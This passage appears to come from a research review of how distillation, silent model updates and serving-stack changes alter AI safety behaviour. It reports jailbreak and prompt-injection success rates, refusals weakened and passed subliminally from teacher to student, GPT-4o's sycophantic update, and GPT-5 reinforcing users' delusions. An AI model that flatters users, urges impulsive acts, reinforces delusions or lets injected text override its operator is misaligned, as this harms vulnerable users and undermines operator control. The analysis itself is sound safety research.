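| Qwen 32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0% → 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

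Four students were worse at recognizing risk and four refused less often, but harmful replies became less common in four of the six pairs. The refusal rate alone would overstate the loss of safety. The clearest loss was in recognizing discrimination, where all six students scored lower than the chat models and the 7B student's accuracy fell by 25 points.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues present the table's results as comparisons before and after distillation, but that is accurate only for the 70B model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the other five students started from base models that had not been trained as chat assistants. The table still helps someone choosing between a student and the ordinary chat model, but most of it does not measure how distillation changed existing refusals.

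*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the 70B student, its starting model Llama-3.3-70B and its teacher R1, with GPT-4o as the main judge. The first four rows give the share of safe behaviour (higher is better), and the last two give attack success rates (lower is better).

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | R1 student (70B) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, based on laws and company policies: safe | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
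| Requests for help with cyberattacks: safe | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter: safe | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing conversations: safe | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks: attack success | 82.1% | 74.6% | 73.9% |
| Prompt injection: attack success | 25.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% |

Zhou and colleagues' jailbreak results show a modest improvement in safety after distillation, although they conclude that distillation reduced safety in every test. In some cases, they saw reasoning models identify the danger in their reasoning and then give a fairly safe reply, which may explain the improvement. Over-refusal hardly changed. Llama fully answered 96.8% of XSTest's harmless questions, and the student 94.8%.

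Prompt injection is text that tries to override a model's instructions, so this row helps show whether the student still obeys its operator. The whole increase came from direct injections, where the user writes the overriding text. Their success rate rose from 15.8% to 33.7%, while injections hidden in other material succeeded 58.2% of the time against both models. A business that replaced Llama with the student would have had a more capable assistant whose instructions users could override more easily.

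When the student did misbehave, it was also more effective than Llama. In the phishing test, a grader scored persuasive skill from 0 to 5, and Llama averaged 1.61, the student 1.96 and R1 2.89. An attack success rate doesn't reflect this difference because it counts clumsy and convincing phishing messages equally.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting training data for harmful content may not be enough to stop a student model from picking up its teacher's unsafe traits. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. This seems to happen only when the teacher and student share a starting model.

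A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose a teacher and its student each compute a refusal score as *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*, with all weights starting at 1. A harmful request has the inputs 0 and 1, so it scores 1. Lowering the teacher's second weight to 0.5 halves that score. On a harmless request with the inputs 1 and 1, the teacher now scores 1.5 and the student still scores 2. Training the student to match the teacher on this request lowers both of the student's weights equally, to 0.75. The student's score on the harmful request then falls from 1 to 0.75, half as much as the teacher's fell, although the training data contained no harmful requests. If a model's refusals depended only on weights that the harmless request does not use, this training would leave them unchanged.

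König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured the effect in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They weakened each teacher's refusals by five different amounts, collected its answers to harmless prompts and trained students on them. A control student learned from the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The transfer ratio *τ* compares the rise in the student's attack success rate, relative to the control student, with the rise in the teacher's:

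$$\tau = \frac{\text{student} - \text{control student}}{\text{weakened teacher} - \text{original teacher}}$$

For the most weakened Qwen teacher, the rates were 60%, 6%, 92% and 4%, so *τ* is 54/88, or 0.61. Qwen students became less safe even when the teacher was only moderately compromised. A teacher with an attack success rate of 23% produced a student with a rate of 12%. Llama students were less affected. The student's rate was still 5% when the teacher's was 45%, but it rose to 25% when the teacher's reached 94%.

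The experiment used only 100 test prompts and one judge, and it had no control that shifted the teacher's activations in a random direction. Such a control would show whether the transfer depends on refusal specifically or on any disturbance of the teacher. The filter removed only broken replies, so a visible habit in the remaining ones, such as agreeing without caveats, might account for part of the effect.

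Subliminal learning is unlikely to explain most of the losses in this section, because DeepSeek's students and R1 have different starting models, and a smaller model can't share all of a larger one's starting weights even in the same family. The danger is greatest when a developer trains a new version of a model on an earlier version's replies. If the earlier version was compromised, the new one may be unsafe even when the data set is clean.

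### Distilling without losing refusals

Some remedies limit the damage during distillation. Ma and colleagues combine two of them. *Low-entropy masking* skips half of the tokens in each worked solution, namely those where the student's own prediction is already most certain. *Slow tuning* limits how far the weights can move in each pass through the data. If *θ* stands for the weights before a pass and *θ′* for the weights after it, and the distance between them exceeds a limit *c*, the software keeps only part of the change:

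$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{c}{\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert}\,(\theta' - \theta)$$

If a pass moves the weights by 0.4 and the limit is 0.1, the student keeps a quarter of the change. The limit is meant to preserve refusals by keeping the weights near their starting point.

| Student | Safe replies: original | Ordinary distillation | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.0% | 16.3% | 68.8% |
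| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 71.3% | 45.0% | 66.3% |

The test had 80 prompts, so the 5-point differences between the original and protected versions of Llama and BLOOM are four replies each. The improvement over ordinary distillation is much larger. However, all three protected students learned less about the kind of reasoning problem used in training than they did with ordinary distillation. Qwen, for example, scored 36.0% instead of 64.5%. On other reasoning tests, all three did slightly better than after ordinary distillation. The method therefore suits a developer who wants a generally better small model more than one who wants to teach it a particular task.

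Another approach uses separate teachers for safety and skill. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, apply it to a model that an attacker has fine-tuned to perform a useful task and answer harmful requests. The student learns to match the original, safe model on harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model, which has the skill, on task prompts. The loss is a KL divergence over the teacher's most likely tokens, with all other tokens grouped together. Despite the paper's title, its algorithm scores tokens from a fixed data set, not from replies the student writes.

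In one setting, an attacker used a custom prompt template and the defender repaired the model with its standard chat template. The share of harmful replies fell from 65.0% to 2.3% for Llama-2-7B, from 60.0% to 11.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.1% to 5.1% for Gemma-2-9B. But the first figure in each pair was measured with the attacker's template and the second with the defender's, so the repair may not account for the whole drop. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the templates leaves some risk. The models kept nearly all of their skill at writing database queries, and two improved slightly. Unlike the patch for quantized models described earlier, this repair copies the safe model's probabilities directly.

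Developers can also add safety training after distillation. Zhang, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and its six students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning problems. Refusals on CHiSafetyBench rose by 18.4 points overall and harmful replies fell by 1.5 points, without a notable loss of reasoning ability. *RealSafe-R1* takes a similar approach, using 15,000 examples of safety-conscious reasoning that R1 itself generated under explicit instructions about when to refuse. A teacher can therefore produce good safety training data even if its ordinary replies are unsuitable for that purpose.

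### Does a safer teacher produce a safer student?

Deliberative alignment is a form of distillation designed to transfer safety. A reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant safety policy, and writes its reasoning and a reply. A reward model filters the results. The student then trains on the prompt, reasoning and reply without the policy, so it learns to apply the policy from memory.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested distillation with seven teachers and six students and found that it made the students harder to jailbreak. An attack that revises its prompt after each failure succeeded 68% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B before distillation and 18% after. Its success rate against Llama-3.2-1B fell from 88% to 68%.

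The students were still less safe than their teachers, and the safest teachers did not reliably produce the safest students. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful replies on the training prompts, but some students ended up less safe after learning from a larger teacher than from a smaller one. The choice of teacher also affected general ability. For example, Qwen2.5-14B lost about half its score on general tests after learning from a teacher with only 1.5 billion weights.

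Pathmanathan and Huang traced many of the failures to the original model, meaning the student before distillation, so a student's safety depends on the model it started from as well as on its teacher. The student's activations were closer to the original model's when it gave unsafe replies than when it gave safe ones. On many prompts where the student's first reply was unsafe, more than half of eight sampled replies were safe. Choosing the reply whose activations least resembled the original model's cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but also somewhat reduced general ability.

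Testing the teacher can't replace testing the student. On MultiJail, o1-mini had an attack success rate of 3.1%, while its three main students averaged 8.6% to 19.7%. R1 and its 70B student had nearly the same jailbreak results, but the student was three times as likely to respond safely to requests for help with cyberattacks. Because the direction of the difference varies from test to test, deployers can't simply assume that students are somewhat less safe. They need to test the student itself, and giving the same prompts to the model as it was before distillation will show whether distillation made it refuse less often.

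## What has changed behind model names that stayed the same?

Quantizing or distilling a model produces new weights, which anyone who has them can compare with the original. Outsiders can't do this with a hosted model, because they see only its replies. The evidence of changes therefore comes from researchers who repeated a test, from users' complaints and from the providers' own accounts. These are the main documented cases since 2023:

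| Period | Service | What changed | Who drew attention to it | Before-and-after safety figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–June 2023 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | New snapshots | Researchers | Yes |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Training | Users and OpenAI | No |
| August–September 2025 | Claude | Routing, server settings, compiler | Users | No |
| August–October 2025 | GPT-5 chat model | Unclear | Researchers | Yes |
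| December 2025 | Grok | Unclear | Public reports | No |
| March–April 2026 | Claude Code | Reasoning setting, caching, system prompt | Users | No |
| May–August 2026 | ChatGPT's default model | New versions | OpenAI | Yes |

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's API offered a March and a June snapshot of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Developers who used the alias gpt-3.5-turbo got a different snapshot whenever OpenAI redirected the name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions the same prompts. Their safety test had 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, and they labelled every reply by hand. They then repeated the questions inside AIM, a popular jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot.

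| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers sensitive questions | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Answers them inside the jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Writes code that passes as returned | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Writes code that passes once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4 became much harder to misuse, while GPT-3.5 hardly changed. GPT-3.5's increase from 2% to 8% amounts to only six questions and could be chance. Chen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4, but we can't tell from the replies alone whether the company retrained the model or put a filter in front of it.

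GPT-4 also gave opinions far less often, answering 97.6% of 1,506 questions from public opinion polls in March and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its opinions changed. To check whether randomness explained the changes, the researchers ran each GPT-3.5 version twice. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Few studies of hosted models include such a check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this check the closest published counterpart to its own test for false alarms.

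The largest losses were in following instructions, but they are open to a serious objection, because some of the tests measured changes of format. When users asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4's success rate fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets but capitalized the answer. It also put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version solved more problems than the March version.

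A similar problem affects the best-known result, that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half of the test numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite, usually without working through the steps it was told to follow. Giving the same answer every time would score 50%, so the June figure is a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability. Chen and colleagues reply that a change of format is still a problem for software that reads the output.

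The objection does not apply to the refusal figures, since humans read those replies. It is also weaker for an instruction that resembles an operator's standing rule. When GPT-4 was told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" in answering the sensitive questions, it followed the instruction 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. The June version had more occasions to apologize because it refused more often, but its refusals rose by only 16 points in the ordinary test, compared with a 55-point drop in following the instruction.

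Both versions of GPT-4 followed three simple formatting instructions about equally well when given one at a time, but performance dropped by 24% in the later version when it was asked to remove quotation marks and add commas in the same reply. Testing only single instructions could have missed this further loss.

The changes were smaller on standard benchmarks. Chen and colleagues cite ChatLog, a project that recorded ChatGPT's replies over time and found that most shifts were below 5%.

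### Prompts that stop working

A developer's prompt can perform worse on a new model even if that model is better overall. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) had five GPT-3.5 models label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts. They treated each of the ten pairs of models as an update, and accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons.

Most of these pairs had different names, so a developer would have known about the change. The exception was the move from the March to the June 2023 snapshot of gpt-3.5-turbo, which users of the alias received automatically. On a set of 1,000 comments, the update lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but raised it from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples. Because the effect depends on the prompt, a developer can't tell from results with someone else's prompt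 whether an update helps or harms their own product.

Only 41 of those comments were toxic, so more than half of the simplest prompt's loss must come from harmless comments that the new snapshot wrongly flagged, which is moderation's equivalent of over-refusal. The second test set, of discussions on the programming site GitHub, showed the opposite pattern: across all the updates, 90% of the new errors were toxic discussions that the newer model missed.

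Ma, Yang and Kästner also tested whether the new errors were borderline cases by asking each question 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. In 63.8% of cases where an update turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model gave the same answer every time. Quantization, by contrast, mostly changes decisions that were already close. Testers can therefore concentrate on borderline prompts when a model has been quantized, but doing so after a provider's update could miss most of the new errors.

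### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch, all under the same name. The last update made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health.

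OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it already used to train GPT‑4o. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second account a few days later, OpenAI wrote that several changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data, may have combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

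An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a balanced reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the balanced reply. If the two signals count equally, the balanced reply averages 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70, so training favours flattery, although nobody intended to reward it.

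OpenAI's evaluations of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. It also passed the safety tests that could block a launch, but these focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive signals from users.

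A refusal test would probably not have caught the problem either, because such tests contain harmful requests, and asking for approval of an impulsive decision is not that kind of request.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within five days, people using "GPT-4o" could have encountered the old model, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and the old one again. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o just before the update couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

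OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce such changes in future, to test for sycophancy before launch and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for delaying a release. The change in behaviour is well established, since OpenAI admitted it and reversed it, but its size is unknown because OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for the two versions.

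### Three faults in Claude's serving stack

A model's replies can also change while its weights stay the same. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports the three causes that Anthropic found:

- A routing error, related to how much text a model can read at once, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
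- A wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted replies. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip, interfered with the step that selects the highest-scoring tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic attributed the complaints to the bugs alone. Many users suspected cost-cutting when a service got worse, but Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so each bug produced different symptoms in different places, and the reports did not point to any single cause.

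Anthropic's account concerned output quality, and InfoQ mentions no measurements of refusal. A fault in token selection could also affect refusals, since they often depend on which of two opening tokens scores higher. But a safety test could easily have missed such an effect. If a fault lowered the refusal rate by 20 percentage points on the 16% of requests it affected, the overall rate would fall by only 3.2 points. A test run before the fault began or after it was fixed would not detect it.

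### GPT-5 between August and October 2025

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) document the clearest reversal in safety behaviour under one API name. They tested gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias that OpenAI provides so developers can try the model used in ChatGPT. Another language model played a user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of mania or had a pseudoscientific theory. In each of 14 conversations of 20 turns, a GPT-5 judge counted and rated good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion.

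The researchers compared their early October results with mid-August results from the benchmark SpiralBench for the same 14 opening prompts. In August, bad behaviour was about ten times as common as good behaviour. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and a different team ran the August tests. However, the equivalent alias for GPT-4o gave about the same results on both dates. If a difference in method had caused the reversal, it should have affected GPT-4o as well, so a real change in the GPT-5 service is the better explanation.

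OpenAI may have described the cause itself. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on 3 October the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and measured a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards. The dates are consistent with this explanation, but the link to the API alias is an inference.

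A safety result for a model alias needs a date, and it may not describe ChatGPT even on that date. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT interface as through the API. They conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if the deployed system can change so much, but that goes too far, since their own GPT-4o results held up for two months.

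Kirgis and colleagues also describe a router in ChatGPT that moved especially sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* reported that, after the October update, the router could instead move them from GPT-5's thinking model to the faster GPT-5 Instant, because OpenAI had trained only Instant for such cases. The routing may well have made replies safer, as OpenAI intended. But anyone testing the thinking model through the API would not have measured the replies that a distressed user of that model received in ChatGPT, and Kirgis and colleagues found no way to test the router automatically.

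### Grok in December 2025

Reports emerged in late December 2025 that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could generate sexualized images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

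The reports document a safety failure, but they are weak evidence of a silent update. Grok may have become less safe shortly before the reports, or it may have had the weakness for months before anyone publicized it. Without a dated record of versions, outsiders can't tell which happened, and regulators can't easily confirm that a fix reached every user.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become much worse. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". Many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened the model to save money or free computing power for its more advanced model, Mythos. Anthropic confirmed that it had adjusted the default level of reasoning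 but denied both motives.

A fuller explanation followed in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes:

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March – 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Faster but slightly less capable replies |
| 26 March – 10 April | A caching bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
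| 16–20 April | A system prompt instruction limited the length of replies | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API. Two developers using the same model name in the same week could therefore have seen different behaviour, depending on whether they called the model through the API or the SDK.

Users were right that something had changed, and partly right that Anthropic had done it on purpose. The company knowingly accepted slightly lower capability in exchange for speed, and announced the new default in a message inside the product. The other two problems were mistakes. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that computing power was scarce across the industry but said the problems had specific technical causes. No public evidence supports the theory about Mythos, although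 outsiders cannot check Anthropic's denial.

The case also shows why complaints are weak evidence of a change. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems, and the caching bug took more than a week to find. Even when a model hasn't changed, some users will get a run of poor replies by chance, and people who have read that it is getting worse are more likely to notice its mistakes. User approval is no more reliable, since early testers liked GPT-4o's sycophantic update.

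A surge of complaints is a good reason to repeat a safety test, but it can't replace one. The complaints about Claude Code concerned programming, and Anthropic reported no change in refusals or jailbreak resistance. A fault of this kind may still put agents at risk. Claude kept working after its earlier reasoning was deleted, so it had no record of why it had chosen its approach. Nobody has published a test of whether it broke more of its operators' rules as a result.

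### Updates with published safety scores

OpenAI provided much better evidence in 2026. In May and June, it updated GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, without renaming it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card published in August, gives safety scores for all three versions and for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that replaced it. Each score is the share of replies to difficult prompts that did not break OpenAI's policies, so higher is better. The last row covers long simulated conversations.

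| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.913 | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |
| Self-harm | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
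| Self-harm, long conversations | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

The May update improved most of these scores, some of them greatly. In June, the model became safer on self-harm but scored lower on hate and on sexual content involving minors. Some of these changes may be due to chance. For example, two failures in 57 prompts would produce the June score for hate. Overall, though, the updates made GPT-5.5 Instant safer, and a customer who relied on the original scores would have underestimated its safety.

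OpenAI found that Sol, the August replacement, was significantly worse than the June version on gore, on sexual content and on self-harm in long conversations, and about the same on jailbreaks. It ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use of ChatGPT. OpenAI added a filter against graphic sexual content. For self-harm, a trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI said it would investigate why the trial and the safety tests disagreed.

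The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" came to refer to two models. ChatGPT used the August version, while ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex kept the July version. OpenAI distinguishes them by month in the system card but doesn't directly compare their safety scores. It also warns against comparing scores from different system cards, so readers can't tell from its published figures whether the newer Sol is less safe than the older one.

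## What does pinning an API version guarantee?

A developer can avoid some of this confusion by *pinning* a version, which means calling the model by a name that refers to one fixed snapshot. Most providers promise not to change the snapshot's weights. They promise much less about the serving stack, which also affects what the model refuses. They also eventually withdraw the snapshot.

### From a name to a reply

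These two requests to OpenAI's API differ only in the name of the model:

```
{"model": "gpt-4o",            "temperature": 0, "input": "How do I kill a frozen process?"}
{"model": "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", "temperature": 0, "input": "How do I kill a frozen process?"}
```

Each request goes through three steps:

1. The API looks up the name. The second name is a snapshot. The first is an alias, so the API replaces it with the snapshot that the alias currently points to.
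2. A router picks a machine that runs this snapshot.
3. The serving stack adds any system prompt, runs its filters and draws the tokens of the reply.

In spring 2026, OpenAI pointed the `gpt-4o` alias to the August 2024 snapshot, so requests for the alias and for that snapshot reached the same model. But OpenAI also offered a November 2024 snapshot and could have redirected the alias at any time. Pinning fixes the first step, the choice of snapshot, but the provider still controls the other two.

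Some aliases often switch to a new model. For example, `chat-latest` gives developers the model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists its release in early May 2026 and further updates on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. The first two updates probably correspond to the May and June versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, which had different safety scores. A developer who tested the alias three times in two months could have got three different results with the same code.

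Dates in model names used to distinguish snapshots from aliases, but providers have begun to drop them. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic changed its naming with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, which is also named `gpt-6-astra`. In Google's cloud documentation from March 2026, the alias `gemini-2.5-pro` points to a stable version also called `gemini-2.5-pro`. Developers therefore have to look up whether a name is pinned.

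Undated names also make it harder to tell which version a published result describes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists a single snapshot, `gpt-5.6-sol`, although OpenAI's system card distinguishes a July and an August version. The August changelog lists new prices and speeds for `gpt-5.6-sol` but no new version, which suggests that the API still serves the July model.

### What each provider promises

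The table compares the terms published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, whose Azure cloud hosts OpenAI's models and others. It also includes Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the Bedrock identifiers for one OpenAI model. Google has renamed Vertex AI, its cloud service for Gemini, and now covers it in the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

| Service | Example of a fixed name | What should stay fixed | What can change automatically | Retirement |
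|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | The version, for consistent performance and behaviour | Aliases such as `gpt-5.6` and `chat-latest` | 6 months' notice, 3 for specialized variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | `claude-opus-5` | Weights and configuration | Short aliases of models before the 4.6 generation | A separate schedule for each model |
| Gemini API | `gemini-3.5-flash` | The model, "usually" | Names ending in `-latest`, with 2 weeks' notice | At least 2 weeks' notice for previews |
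| Vertex AI | `gemini-2.0-flash-lite-001` | The stable version | Aliases, which follow the newest stable version | Dates listed for each model |
| Azure | `gpt-4o`, version 2024-11-20 | Weights and API | Many deployments, which move to a new model at retirement | 18 months after launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before |
| Bedrock | `anthropic.claude-opus-5` | The Claude snapshot, as on Anthropic's API | The region that handles a request, for names starting with `global.` | Its own dates, sometimes months after the developer's |

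Google makes the weakest promise. It advises most production apps to use a stable model, but says only that such models "usually don't change". Microsoft makes the strongest promise. It fixes the weights of generally available models and states that security patches to the software around them don't affect outputs, though customers can't check that from outside. Anthropic is more candid, acknowledging that infrastructure updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

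Every pinned version also has an end date. OpenAI will shut down `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, a dated snapshot of GPT-5, on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. After that, most outsiders will not be able to repeat a safety test of that snapshot through OpenAI's API, although OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for continued access.

OpenAI can shut down a model snapshot with less notice than its general policy suggests. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down two snapshots of GPT-4o and one of GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of the six it promises for generally available models. The policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance concerns, but OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice in its list.

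On Azure, a deployment pinned to one model can end up running another after the first is retired. When Microsoft retired the May and August 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it automatically moved customers' standard deployments to GPT-5.1. OpenAI kept the August snapshot available on its own API, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as its replacement. In April 2026, two businesses that had chosen `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` could therefore have been running different models, GPT-5.1 through Azure and GPT-4o through OpenAI.

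Azure customers with standard deployments can choose among three upgrade settings. The deployment can switch to a new version as soon as Microsoft makes it the default, switch only when the current version retires, or never switch and stop working at retirement. The last setting has an advantage for an application where refusals matter, because someone has to choose the replacement and can test it first. The time for testing is limited, because Microsoft makes the replacement available about 90 days before retirement on its most widely available kind of deployment, and about 30 days before for customers who reserve capacity in particular regions.

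### Changes behind a pinned name

Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing model ID. But it lists parts of the serving infrastructure that can change: the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each token. "Configuration" evidently doesn't cover these parts, although all three can affect the results of a safety test.

The safety classifiers matter most, because a provider can make these filters stricter or looser without changing the model. A customer who had pinned Claude Fable 5 would still have been affected when Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August 2026. Pinning also would not have protected customers from the three faults in Claude's serving stack in 2025.

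OpenAI's *Changelog* records similar changes. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by optimizing the software that runs it, without changing the weights. In March, it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images and told developers they didn't need to do anything. In September, a more serious image bug turned up in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after their release. OpenAI fixed it without changing the model names and recommended that developers who use images rerun their evaluations.

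OpenAI announced these changes with a date, so they were not silent updates, but they show that the system behind a pinned name can change. Suppose a tester had sent GPT-6 Sol harmful requests written inside pictures on 23 September. The model might have failed to read some of them, and the tester would have counted those failures as safe replies. After the fix, the same model under the same name might have read and answered them. OpenAI published no refusal rates from before and after the fix, so whether this happened is unknown.

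OpenAI says the 40% speed-up did not change the model or its weights, but does not claim that behaviour stayed exactly the same. Such differences are probably small in most cases, but could still reverse a borderline refusal.

### 69,600 readings of a fingerprint

Security researchers have long dealt with a similar problem in ordinary software, where a warning about a program is useful only if readers can tell which version it concerns. Ristea and Mavroudis borrow the idea to define when a model's name is a stable reference. Let *i* be a name, and let *r*(*i*; *c*) be the complete configuration that a request with this name reaches on occasion *c*. The name is stable over a set of occasions *C* if it always leads to the same configuration *s*:

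$$r(i; c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

The set *C* can cover a period, a region or a group of users, and a name's stability depends on how broad the set is. The name "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT may have been stable on a single morning in April 2025, but not over the last week of that month. Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim *bound* if the name it uses is stable over the occasions on which people will rely on the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the system that someone tested, but nobody can use the name to find that system again.

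Programmers detect changes to a file with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. OpenAI's API returns a similar-looking field, `system_fingerprint`, with each reply to identify the backend configuration that produced it. OpenAI has advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six model names from one account in the United States, with a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed (the starting value for random choices). They sent requests in batches of 100 and collected 11,600 fingerprints for each name, 69,600 in all.

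| Name | Type | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4.1` | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4o` | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

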